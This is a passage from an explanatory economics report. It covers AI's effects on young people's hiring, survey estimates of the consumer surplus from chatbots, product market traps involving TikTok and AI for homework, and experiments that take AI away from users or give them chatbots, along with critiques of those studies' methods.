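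| Permanent contracts | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| New hires | −28% | −7.5% |
| Departures | −23% | −6% |

Hiring fell sharply in exposed occupations (first row), but departures fell too (second row), so the number of jobs changed much less. The article's headline figure, 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year, counts only hiring. Suppose an exposed occupation used to have 100 hires and 100 departures a year. It now has 72 hires and 77 departures, so it loses 5 jobs a year, while a similar occupation with little exposure loses between 1 and 2. The 20-point difference in hiring thus corresponds to a difference of 3 to 4 jobs a year.

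The two rows are also connected, because firms that lose fewer people have fewer vacancies to fill, and workers who see few vacancies are less likely to leave. Young people who already have a job are fairly secure but may be stuck in it, while most of the harm falls on those still looking. As in Denmark, total employment did not differ significantly between firms that reported using AI intensively and other firms, according to Banque de France.

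### Why the estimates disagree

The American, Danish and French researchers all found that young people were doing worse in exposed occupations, but they disagree about whether AI is the reason, largely because they compare different groups. Comparing exposed with less exposed occupations captures everything that has happened to office work since 2022, including any effect of AI. Comparing firms that use AI with firms in the same occupations that do not removes most of the other shocks, but also any effect of AI that reaches both kinds of firm. For example, a company that does not yet use AI might stop hiring trainees because its managers expect AI to do the trainees' work next year. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that this would bias their estimates towards zero.

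Firms also choose whether to adopt AI, and growing firms may be more likely to do so. If adopters would have grown faster than their rivals anyway, their growth could hide jobs that AI replaced. Humlum and Vestergaard found that adopters and non-adopters had followed similar paths before 2022, which makes this bias less likely in Denmark. In the United States, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not check which firms used AI because ADP anonymises its clients. They did find that employment of exposed young workers fell most steeply, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most, and fell least in the states that use it least.

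Results also depend on whether researchers measure exposure by occupation, firm or industry. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a review that argues against new AI regulation, describes two studies with contrasting results. Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis found that more exposed American industries gained jobs and raised wages, especially for younger and better educated workers, although roles that AI could directly replace declined. Bouke Klein Teeselink found that more exposed British firms cut junior jobs. Both could be right if an industry adds jobs overall while some of its firms and roles shrink.

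The evidence suggests that young people have found it harder to get into occupations exposed to AI since 2022, and that AI may be one cause. The Danish results make it unlikely that firms' own use of chatbots was the main cause up to the end of 2024. The case that AI is a cause has become stronger since then, because the American gap kept growing after interest rates peaked.

### A gap between groups is not an effect on everyone

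Even a perfect comparison between exposed and less exposed workers would not answer the largest question, which is how AI changed total employment. It would only show how one group fared relative to the other, and AI may have affected both. Of every 100 young people in the ADP sample in November 2022, about 57 worked in the more exposed jobs and 43 in the less exposed ones. Employment has since fallen 11% in the first group and risen 10% in the second, so there are now about 51 and 47, or 98 in total. AI's effect on that total depends on what would have happened without it. Each row of the table is based on the assumption that, without AI, both kinds of job would have grown at the same rate.

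| Growth without AI | Effect on more exposed jobs | Effect on less exposed jobs | Effect on all jobs for young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10% | −12 | 0 | −12 |
| −2% | −5 | +5 | 0 |
| −5% | −3 | +6 | +3 |

Every row fits the same data, including the 19% gap, and satisfies the parallel-trends assumption. In the top row, AI destroyed jobs. In the middle row, young people who would have become junior analysts took other jobs instead. That might still reduce welfare if those jobs pay less or offer no path to better ones, but it is a different problem with different remedies. In the bottom row, AI created jobs on balance, perhaps because cheaper office work let firms expand and hire more people for other work. Employment of every older age group at these firms has grown since 2022, so the bottom row also requires that something other than AI was holding back young people's employment.

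Comparing more and less exposed groups shows how outcomes change with exposure, but not the effect common to both groups, which economists call the "missing intercept". If AI made goods and services cheaper for everyone, or lowered everyone's wages, that effect would cancel out in the comparison. DG Trésor, the French treasury, also finds the net effect on employment still uncertain in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), since AI can replace workers but can also raise productivity and so increase demand for them.

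Humlum and Vestergaard do more than most to fill in the missing number. They show that the 11 occupations they studied kept a stable share of about 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark. In their economic model, adopters affect other workers mainly by growing, shrinking or changing what they pay, and adopters did none of these. They also asked workers whether chatbots had affected their earnings, and 99.5% of non-users said no. This is reasonable evidence that effects on Danish pay were small up to 2024. It relies on the model, though, and a worker could easily fail to notice that her pay would have risen faster without AI.

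The two-lottery design avoids the problem by keeping some areas without the programme. Facebook's 2004 rollout also left some colleges waiting for access, though not by design. Economists can no longer find an American labour market that AI has not touched, so they need a model of the whole economy to estimate the total effect.

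## What people say AI is worth to them

When AI has reached everyone, researchers have no unaffected group to compare users with, but they can still ask users how much they would lose without it. The usual measure is willingness to accept (WTA), the smallest payment for which a person would give up a product. A survey can collect WTA in days, and it gives a dollar value even for free products.

### Why GDP misses free products

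Suppose a student would pay up to \$30 a month for a chatbot, and the developer charges \$20. Her consumer surplus is \$10, the difference between what the chatbot is worth to her and what she pays. If the developer stops charging, her surplus rises to \$30, but the chatbot's contribution to GDP falls from \$20 to zero because GDP counts products at the prices people pay. If she then cancels a \$15 translation service because the chatbot also translates, GDP falls by another \$15.

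Willingness to accept (WTA) is the smallest payment for which a user would give up a product. A student who values a paid chatbot at \$30 and pays \$20 for it would give it up for \$10, because she would also save the fee. Her WTA therefore equals her consumer surplus at the market price, as Nguyen points out in *What is generative AI worth?* Economists could instead ask what she would pay to keep the chatbot, but her answer would usually be lower, because people tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and nobody can pay more than they have. Studies of AI users mostly ask about WTA because these people already have the product.

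Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, explored measuring the value of digital products by offering many people online a choice between a product and money. GDP-B, a supplement to GDP that adds the benefits of free and new goods, draws on this method. According to slides by Collis, counting Facebook alone adds 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth between 2004 and 2017, and counting better smartphones adds 0.63 points.

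### From one question to \$172 billion

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the method to chatbots. In March 2026 they surveyed 2,000 American adults who had used generative AI, and kept 1,908 responses. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched the sample to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The main question, answered yes or no, was whether the person would give up "all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for a month, starting the next morning, in return for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, drawn at random from \$1, \$10, \$20, \$50, \$100, \$200 and \$500.

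One answer says little about one person. A woman who accepts \$50 has a WTA of \$50 or less, and that is all anyone learns about her. But because chance decided who saw which sum, the share of people who refuse \$50 is a fair estimate of the share of all users who value AI at more than \$50. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the shares at the seven prices:

$$\Pr(\text{accept } p) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha + \beta \ln p)}}$$

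The median WTA is the price at which half of users accept, which works out at $e^{-\alpha/\beta}$. The mean is the area under the curve of refusals, up to the highest offer:

$$\text{mean WTA} = \int_0^{500} \Pr(\text{refuse } p)\,dp$$

The area under a curve showing the share of users who refuse each offer to give up AI equals their mean valuation. If one user values AI at \$1 and another at \$3, both refuse any offer below \$1, and only the second refuses offers between \$1 and \$3. The area is 1 × \$1 plus ½ × \$2, or \$2, the average of their valuations.

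The last step is to multiply the mean by the number of users and by 12 months. The number of users comes from the census count of adults aged 18 to 64 and another survey's estimate of the share who use generative AI.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA for one month | \$98.00 | \$124.50 |
| Median WTA for one month | \$3.39 | \$11.48 |
| Share of adults who use AI | 48% | 56% |
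| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | \$116.2 billion | \$172.3 billion |

Elsewhere the paper gives the 2025 median as \$2.27, so a figure more precise than "about \$3" isn't justified. Consumers worldwide spent an estimated \$14.2 billion on the main companies' generative AI in 2025. If these figures are roughly right, users keep most of the value and developers collect a small part.

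Total surplus grew by \$56 billion between the two surveys. About \$31 billion of that came from higher valuations among the original number of users, about \$20 billion from new users at the original valuation, and the remaining \$5 billion from the increase in valuation applied to the new users. Nguyen's July 2026 update estimates the total at \$183 billion, 58% more than a year earlier. Individual valuations had fallen slightly since March, so the latest growth came from new users. A plausible reason for the fall is that people who start later use AI less. Frequency of use was the strongest predictor of valuation in the March survey, where the median for regular users was about \$37 a month higher than for infrequent ones.

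### How much depends on a few people

Half of users would give up every AI tool for a month for about \$11 or less, which is under a tenth of the mean amount users would accept. The curve has only two parameters, so the published mean and median determine both, which gives an $\alpha$ of about −1 and a $\beta$ of about 0.41.

| Offer for one month without AI | Share of users who would refuse |
|---|---|
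| \$1 | 73% |
| \$10 | 51% |
| \$50 | 35% |
| \$200 | 24% |
| \$500 | 18% |

More than a quarter of users would stop using AI for \$1. Almost half of the \$124.50 comes from the part of the curve above \$200. Only about 270 people saw the \$500 offer, and 12% of them (about 33) refused it. The fitted curve predicts 18%, so it may be somewhat too high in the range that affects the \$124.50 most.

The cap affects the total even more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues set it at \$500 because that was their highest offer, and a different cap on the same curve gives a very different total.

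| Cap on any one person's valuation | Mean per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| \$200 | about \$65 | about \$90 billion |
| \$500 | \$124.50 | \$172 billion |
| \$1,000 | about \$200 | about \$280 billion |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues correctly describe the cap as conservative, since it treats somebody who would refuse \$10,000 as if \$500 were her limit. But when $\beta$ is below 1, the area under the curve grows without limit as the cap rises, so it is probably best to read \$172 billion as the value up to \$500 a month per person.

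Some of the people who refuse \$500 surely mean it. A freelance programmer could lose far more than that by working without AI for a month. But the question was hypothetical, so nobody gave up real money by refusing, and some people may have said no without much thought. If 5% of respondents would refuse any sum for that reason, they add 0.05 × \$500 = \$25 to the mean and about \$35 billion to the total.

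Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that answers to hypothetical questions are often biased, but argue that the bias is probably similar in each survey, which would make the growth more reliable than the level. The median amount users would accept to give up AI for a month also rose, from 52 cents in a small survey in December 2024 to about \$3 the following July and about \$11 in March 2026, and a few extreme answers can't move a median much. The low starting point is a reason to be cautious about totals, however. An earlier estimate by the same group put consumer surplus at \$97 billion for 2024, against about \$7 billion of American revenue, according to Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), even though the typical user would apparently have given up AI for a month for about 50 cents at the end of that year.

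The wording may also have lowered the valuations. The article quotes the question as asking about "all AI tools", but the questionnaire in its appendix asks about giving up "any AI tool". Somebody who took this to mean one tool of her choice would ask for very little, because she could switch to another. The one-month period is also short. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues note, a person could lose more than 12 times as much from a year without AI as from a month without it, because she can't postpone her work for that long.

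The \$172 billion is the value of having all these tools compared with having none. A single product adds much less if its users can easily switch to another. Among people who used AI equally often, those who used several tools did not value it more than those who used one, and valuations did not differ significantly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. For most people, one chatbot is probably a good substitute for another. An agency that wants to know what its maize chatbot adds should ask growers how much money they would accept to give up that chatbot while keeping everything else on their phones. The answer might be close to zero even if growers value AI highly.

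### Whose dollars count

Adding up WTA across people, like adding up equivalent incomes, gives more weight to those for whom a dollar matters less. An AI tool that is as good as a 2% raise for a user earning \$1,000 a month is worth \$20 to her, while one that is as good as a 1% raise for a user earning \$10,000 is worth \$100. The dollar total favours the second tool by five to one. The poorer user may also accept \$15 to go without AI for a month because her rent is due, in which case the \$15 reflects her need for cash more than the AI's value to her.

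In the American survey this distortion is probably modest. People with higher incomes gave slightly higher valuations, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how people used AI. The distortion would be much larger in a comparison of countries, since a sum that an American would ignore could be a week's income for a Kenyan shopkeeper. An evaluator who knows each respondent's income can apply distributional weights before adding up the valuations.

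Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their study is not a full welfare analysis. It leaves out developers' profits and effects on other people, such as faster scientific discovery or a general loss of expertise. It also counts AI's value to the 44% of adults who do not use it as zero. If a graduate cannot find a first job because of AI and uses a chatbot to write her applications, the total would leave out the harm to her, but her reliance on the chatbot would raise the total.

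### When giving something up alone is the wrong comparison

Asking people how much money they would want to give up an AI tool can overstate its value when they compete with each other. Suppose 100 people are competing for 10 jobs and all use the tool for their applications. If one applicant alone gave it up, her chance of getting a job would fall from 10% to about 3%. If a job is worth \$3,000 to each applicant, each would want about \$200 to stop using the tool, so a survey would put the consumer surplus at about \$20,000. But everyone's chance would also have been 10% if the tool had never existed, so it has created no value for the applicants.

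The people in this example understand the survey and answer it honestly, but they report what each of them would lose by stopping while everyone else carries on. Measuring welfare requires knowing what everyone would lose if the product were gone. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues developed a way to measure both in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025.

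Write $u(1,X)$ for what a person gets from using a product when a share $X$ of other people use it, and $u(0,X)$ for what she gets without it. Set her position in a world without the product, $u(0,0)$, at zero. With a price of $p$, there are two measures of what the product does for a user:

$$\text{individual surplus} = u(1,X) - p - u(0,X)$$

$$\text{product market surplus} = u(1,X) - p$$

The usual surveys measure individual surplus. This equals product market surplus only if $u(0,X)$ is zero, meaning that other people's use doesn't affect people who abstain. If abstaining becomes unpleasant as a product spreads, $u(0,X)$ is negative and individual surplus is higher than product market surplus. A person is in a "product market trap" when her individual surplus is positive but her product market surplus is negative, so she uses the product but would be better off if nobody did.

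Economists usually treat people's choice of a product as evidence that it benefits them. In the trap, that inference fails even for people who are fully rational and have no trouble with self-control.

### TikTok on campus

Bursztyn and colleagues tested the idea on American college students in 2023. The TikTok part of the study had 371 users and 336 non-users, and a similar experiment covered Instagram. The researchers asked users about deactivating their accounts for four weeks in three situations.

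In the first, the student would quit alone. She chose repeatedly between keeping her account and receiving a given sum, which narrowed her WTA to a \$20 range. A computer would then draw an offer, and if it was at least as high as her WTA, she would quit and receive that amount. Her best strategy is therefore to answer truthfully. A student who needs \$50 but claims to need \$80 misses out on an offer of \$60, and one who claims to need only \$30 may have to quit for \$40.

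The second situation was the same, except that the researchers would also have asked all the other participating students at her university to quit for money. In the third, one randomly chosen student would decide whether all the participating students, including herself, would deactivate. The researchers would pay the others exactly what they needed to be no worse off, so the chooser did not have to worry about harming them. She could ask for money to accept the deactivation, or give up money to make it happen.

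| Average value of four weeks of access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users, quitting alone | \$55 | \$47 |
| Users, when the researchers ask other students to quit too | \$39 | \$37 |
| Users, when everyone taking part quits | −\$24 | −\$6 |
| Users and non-users, when everyone taking part quits | −\$43 | −\$9 |

On the usual measure, TikTok was worth \$55 a month to its users. On the measure that allows for other people, they would have paid \$24 on average to have it shut down for everyone taking part, themselves included. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something for a shutdown. Non-users would have paid more, \$65 on average for TikTok. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same researchers, gives the −\$43 figure, which averages users and non-users in nearly equal numbers. About two thirds of the students who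 started the TikTok survey were users, and the average for that mix would be about −\$38.

The average user expected to be \$79 worse off as the only one without TikTok than in a world where nobody had it, which is the gap between −\$24 and \$55. Among users who said they would prefer a world without the platform, 40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram gave fear of missing out as a reason for staying. A third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction, so fear of missing out is not the only reason people use something they wish did not exist.

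The second row is harder to interpret because students still wanted \$39 to leave TikTok when the others were leaving too. If they dislike a campus full of TikTok users, one might expect them to lose interest in the app at that point. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some like being among the few who can still see the new trends. This would make the trap hard to escape, because each student would be tempted to return even after everyone had agreed to quit.

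There are good reasons to doubt the exact figures. Only 57% of TikTok users agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who refused probably value the app more. The mass shutdown required two thirds of a university's students to sign up, and it never happened. Students in the Instagram experiment put the chance of reaching that number at 45% on average, so they did not treat the choice as purely hypothetical, though it was close to that. "Everyone" in the experiment also meant only the participating students at one university for four weeks, while the rest of the world kept posting.

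Asking students whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform gave mixed support for a trap. Among Instagram users, 57% said yes, compared with the 46% who would pay. Among TikTok users, only 33% said yes, compared with the 60% who would pay. The median Instagram user valued the campus keeping the platform at \$10, so the case for a trap is much stronger for TikTok than for Instagram.

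Two checks make it unlikely that the method itself produces negative numbers. The first situation did not allow for negative valuations, because nobody needs to pay to delete her own account. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore recalculated the averages on the extreme assumption that everyone who needed no payment valued TikTok at −\$210, and the average was still \$38. They also asked students the same questions about smartphone map apps, which few people feel left out for not having. The value of maps fell when everyone would lose them together, but it stayed large and positive.

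The result also fits the study of Facebook's rollout across American colleges, which found that the site's arrival worsened students' mental health while millions of people were choosing to join. A WTA survey at the time would have captured people's desire to join but not the harm to students' mental health.

### Parents and AI for homework

Some of the same researchers then looked for this pattern in AI. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues ran experiments with about 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and Britain. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in August 2026, according to ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026).

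The researchers asked parents how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth \$60, for their child. One participant in 100 would receive either the subscription or cash, under rules that again made it in parents' interest to answer truthfully. Each parent gave four answers, assuming in turn that 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of other teenagers in the state used AI. The rules used the answer for the percentage closest to the true share.

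Parents' offers rose by \$1.83 for every 10 percentage point increase in AI use by other teenagers. That is a rise of about \$11, or more than 60%, between the 20% and 80% scenarios. More than a third of what parents would pay in the 80% scenario therefore depends on other teenagers' use.

In the main experiment, the researchers told 993 American parents that AI improves pupils' performance on writing and language tasks while they are using it. They also told a random half about the Turkish experiment, in which pupils who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse on a later test without it. Those parents became much more pessimistic, and on average thought that AI harmed pupils' thinking skills, while the other parents thought it helped. Yet the parents told about the risk offered only 36 cents less for the subscription, with a 95% confidence interval from \$2.55 less to \$1.83 more.

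Parents' views on what everyone should do changed a lot more. The researchers asked whether they would prefer that no student could use AI tools and that all learned as they had before. Among parents who had read only about the benefits, 44% said yes, compared with 57% of those who had also read about the risk. When parents who wanted a ban were asked why they still let their own child use AI, the most common type of answer, given by about 20%, was that the child would otherwise be at a disadvantage.

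Evidence of harm changed parents' beliefs and their politics but hardly changed their demand for AI. A survey of what AI is worth to parents would have given nearly the same total before and after they learned that it might be hurting their children. A stable or rising consumer surplus is therefore weak evidence that a product is harmless.

Another possible explanation for the results is that parents take other families' use of AI as a sign that it is good. To test this, the researchers truthfully told 674 other parents that either about 40% or about 80% of teenagers in a sample from their state used AI. Parents given the higher figure rated the AI product 0.18 points higher on a ten-point scale, and their support for a ban was 3 points lower, but chance could explain either difference. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that pressure explains the rise in demand better than learning does, which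 seems right, although the tests could have missed a small effect of learning.

The design may also exaggerate the rise. Parents filled in all four amounts on the same screen, which encourages them to vary their answers. Teenagers' actual use was above 70% in almost every state, so the lower scenarios could almost never have determined who got what, though parents did not know that. The researchers excluded about half of the parents who started because they failed a question about how the payment worked.

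### What nobody has priced

The parents' study found two features of a product market trap, since demand rises with other people's use and many buyers would prefer a ban. It does not show that AI is a trap, because it did not measure what a world without AI would be worth to parents. The ban question was yes or no with no money at stake, so the answers cannot be added up into a total gain or loss. Suppose the 57% who want a ban would each pay \$10 for it and the 43% who oppose it would each pay \$30 to stop it. The ban would then leave parents worse off by \$7.20 each on average, although most of them wanted it. If the amounts were reversed, the ban would leave parents better off on average.

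Rising demand could also have a more favorable explanation. In the notation above, parents pay more when $u(1,X) - u(0,X)$ grows with $X$. That happens if life without AI gets worse as AI spreads, but also if AI becomes more useful as it spreads, for example because classmates share good ways of using it. The parents' own explanations support the first possibility, but only a question about everyone giving up AI together could distinguish the two. The study also concerns schoolwork, where pupils compete for marks and university places, and a paid plan that most families would add to free access.

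AI probably resembles maps in some uses and TikTok in others. Asking a chatbot for a recipe or a translation leaves nobody else worse off. In the March 2026 survey, 83% of users looked for information with AI and 55% asked for practical guidance. But 49% used AI for work, which was associated with a higher valuation, and some of that value may come from keeping up with colleagues and competitors. Nobody knows how the \$172 billion divides between the two kinds of use, so it would be a mistake to count the whole sum as a welfare gain or to dismiss it because of students' views of TikTok.

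Schools would be a good place to test this. A researcher could ask parents what they would need to be paid for their own child to do without AI for a term, and then what they would pay, or need to be paid, for the whole year group to do without it. Unlike a university full of TikTok users, a year group is small enough that the school could carry out the shutdown, with supervised study in place of homework. If parents wanted \$40 for their own child to stop alone but would pay \$10 for the whole year group to stop, the school would have good grounds for a common rule. Chicago Booth's *Parents Worry About Their Kids Using AI* notes that the researchers whose work it covers favour collective measures of this sort, such as schools adopting structured AI tools together, over campaigns that tell each family about the risks.

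## Experiments that take AI away from its users

People who answer valuation surveys about AI are predicting what they would lose without it. Researchers can test these predictions by paying people to stop using a product and measuring how their lives change. In these withdrawal experiments, also called deactivation experiments, researchers recruit existing users and randomly choose which of them give up the product. The participants who keep using it show what would have happened otherwise.

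Experiments that withdraw AI become more useful as a product spreads, because a trial that gives people their first chatbot needs people who have never had one, and they are increasingly scarce and unusual. Such a trial also measures only the first weeks of use. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* that comparing existing users with non-users is no substitute for an experiment, because the two groups may have had different social lives to begin with.

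Losing a product can affect people differently from gaining it. A woman who has drafted every letter with AI for three years may be out of practice, so two weeks without it could set her back more than AI helped her when she started. She could also put off her hardest tasks until the two weeks are over, which would make going without AI look easier than it is.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

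The model for these experiments is a study of Facebook. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) recruited 2,743 American users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was \$100 and the mean was \$180. The researchers kept the 61% who had asked for \$102 or less, paid a random third of them \$102 to deactivate, and let the others keep using Facebook.

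People who left Facebook gained about an hour a day and spent more time watching television alone and being with family and friends. They knew less about the news, but their political views were less polarised. They scored slightly higher on an index of subjective well-being than people who had stayed, by 0.09 SD, even though users had demanded a substantial sum to give up Facebook. Evaluators who judge welfare by people's preferences would therefore disagree with those who judge it by people's feelings about whether Facebook was good for its users.

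Some users probably misjudged what Facebook was worth to them. After the break, people who had left asked for less money to leave again, and several weeks later they were using the Facebook app about 22% less than people who had stayed. They may have learned that they needed it less than they thought, or just lost the habit. But an index of happiness and anxiety is a poor measure of some things people value, such as hearing about a friend's new baby. Users who had asked for more than \$102 never entered the lottery, and they may have had good reasons for asking for that much.

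A much larger experiment found smaller effects. Before the 2020 presidential election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to stay off the platform, 27% of them for six weeks and the rest for one (*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, 2025). The six-week break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety more than the one-week break did, by 0.060 SD for Facebook users and 0.041 SD for Instagram users. The Instagram result was no longer significant after correcting for the study's many outcomes. For comparison, the average psychological intervention in one review improved emotional state by 0.27 SD.

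The researchers also tracked phone use and found that people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook did the same with most of it. A withdrawal experiment therefore compares a product with whatever people use instead, which may be a close substitute.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to AI in the summer of 2026. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT as their main AI assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, and randomly assigned 306 to give up all AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to give them up for one day. As in the larger Facebook experiment, the one-day break made the two groups' expectations more alike, because everyone had signed up for the same kind of study.

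A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each participant's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which would reveal messages sent from a phone. The researchers would know about other chatbots used on a phone only if the participant told them. Among those who finished the study, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully.

About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Going without AI still affected their social lives. The table shows the difference between the groups in standard deviations, with p-values in brackets. A dash means the follow-up survey did not cover the outcome.

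| Outcome | During the two weeks | Two weeks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 (0.03) | −0.16 (0.02) |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 (0.02) | – |
| Social support | +0.10 (0.02) | – |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 (0.05) | – |
| Time spent working | −0.05 (0.58) | – |
| Mood | No significant effect | +0.08 (0.29) |
| General well-being | No significant effect | +0.07 (0.32) |

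An effect of 0.10 SD would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The follow-up figures come from the 442 people who answered two weeks after the experiment, when everyone was free to use AI again. At follow-up, the 14-day group also scored 0.18 SD higher on both feeling competent and feeling in control of their lives, although neither difference had been significant at the end of the 14 days.

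When Zhao and colleagues asked the 14-day group how their social interactions had changed, only 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have sought from AI, and about 42% reported little or no change. This gives limited support to their suggestion that people without AI turn to each other, though some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. The heaviest users did not gain most from stopping, as they should have if AI simply used up time that people would have spent together. People who had held their accounts longest did gain more, perhaps because AI had become part of more of their routines, or because early adopters differ from other users.

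### How firm the loneliness result is

The effect on loneliness is about a third of the 0.3 SD that Zhao and colleagues designed the trial to detect at minimum. The p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. A Bonferroni correction for the trial's three primary outcomes would have required a p-value below 0.017, but Zhao and colleagues had reasonable grounds not to correct because they had registered loneliness in advance as a separate hypothesis. They changed their main statistical model after registering it, though an analysis closer to the original plan gave similar estimates.

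By the end of the two weeks, 14% of the 14-day group had dropped out, compared with 26% of the one-day group. The likely reason is that the bonus for complying was \$80 in the first group and \$5.71 in the second. About one in seven of the people in the one-day group who would have stayed for \$80 dropped out. Their absence could explain the whole effect only if their loneliness had fallen by about 0.7 SD more than that of the people who stayed. That is unlikely, but a gap of 0.25 SD would explain a third of the effect.

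Participants also knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, since there is no placebo for ChatGPT, and they could probably guess what the researchers were looking for. At follow-up, the 14-day group reported spending 0.43 SD less time on AI than the other group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in time, messages or sessions. Although the records are noisy and cover only one product, people may have overstated how much the break changed their AI use, and perhaps also how much it changed their loneliness.

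The lack of an effect on mood is uncertain too. The follow-up estimate of +0.08 SD is larger than the 0.060 SD from the big Facebook experiment. However, a study of this size could reliably detect only effects on mood of about 0.2 SD or more. Zhao and colleagues showed that two weeks without AI didn't change people's mood dramatically, but they could have missed an effect as small as the one from leaving Facebook.

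### Who agrees to give up AI

Participants had to accept \$40 a week to abstain, which excluded the people who value AI most. According to the curve behind the \$124.50 monthly valuation of AI, about a quarter of users would refuse \$160 for a month without it, and that quarter accounts for nearly nine tenths of the total value. The trial's result may therefore be right for users who don't much mind losing AI but wrong for someone like a blind man who uses it to read his post.

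In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human, then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had said they preferred an AI. The average effect of a chatbot therefore depends on the share of participants in a trial who wanted one, and that share will differ between trials that recruit people willing to go without AI and trials that recruit people willing to try it.

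Working time did not change, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that the extra socialising did not come at the expense of work. But they measured hours, not output. AI raised output per hour among customer-support agents, so people working the same hours without it may well get less done. An evaluator would have to weigh any lost output against the extra socialising.

### One abstainer in a world full of AI

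Each participant gave up AI while nearly everyone around her kept it. Suppose that Ann, without her chatbot, asks her colleague Ben for help with a spreadsheet. They have a conversation they would not otherwise have had, and Ben spends ten minutes helping. Ben is not in the study, so it doesn't measure how this affects him. If nobody had AI, Ben would also have reasons to ask Ann for help, and both might feel less lonely than Ann does in the study. But everyone's work would also take longer, which could leave less time for friends.

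An experiment that takes AI away from individual users measures the effect of stopping while others continue. As with TikTok, the effect of everyone stopping together could be very different. Allcott and Gentzkow's team note the same limitation for Facebook and Instagram. To measure the effect of people stopping together, researchers would have to randomize whole workplaces or year groups and survey everyone in them, including people who had not been using AI.

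### Trials that give people a chatbot

Other researchers have given people a chatbot or varied which kind people got. Their results seem to conflict, but they compared chatbots with very different things.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time with other people. Every participant had a chatbot, so these changes may have nothing to do with AI, and the researchers mention holidays and the season as possible causes.

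Random assignment does allow a comparison between kinds of chatbot. People who used voice ended up slightly less lonely than people who typed, by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. But Fang and colleagues compared people who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, which partly undoes the randomization. Voice users talked for about six minutes a day and text users typed for a little over four, so at six minutes a day the comparison is between a typical voice user and an unusually keen text user.

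The best-known finding from this trial is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the trial didn't assign how much time people spent, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot for longer, so the chatbot may not have caused these differences. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use it for five minutes or an hour a day.

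The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, instead compared two kinds of conversation with AI. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people in a sample designed to represent the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the rest talked to it about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Straight after the conversation, the group that discussed problems felt slightly worse than the hobby group, by 0.09 on a combined measure of well-being. By the follow-up the gap was 0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04.

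Discussing a problem with a chatbot was thus no better for people than discussing a hobby with one. The trial does not show whether either conversation was better than none, or than talking to a friend. Luettgau and colleagues found that people who followed the chatbot's advice improved more than people who ignored it, but this was also true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to act on advice and to feel better. The researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies and studied only one short conversation per person, so the trial is weak evidence about people in crisis who talk to a chatbot for months.

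*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. It found no significant overall effect on social health, loneliness or relationships. Both groups had a daily task of the same length, so the comparison separates the effect of the companion from the effect of having a daily task. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or larger, or somewhat smaller ones after adjusting for starting scores. It would almost certainly have missed an effect on loneliness as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

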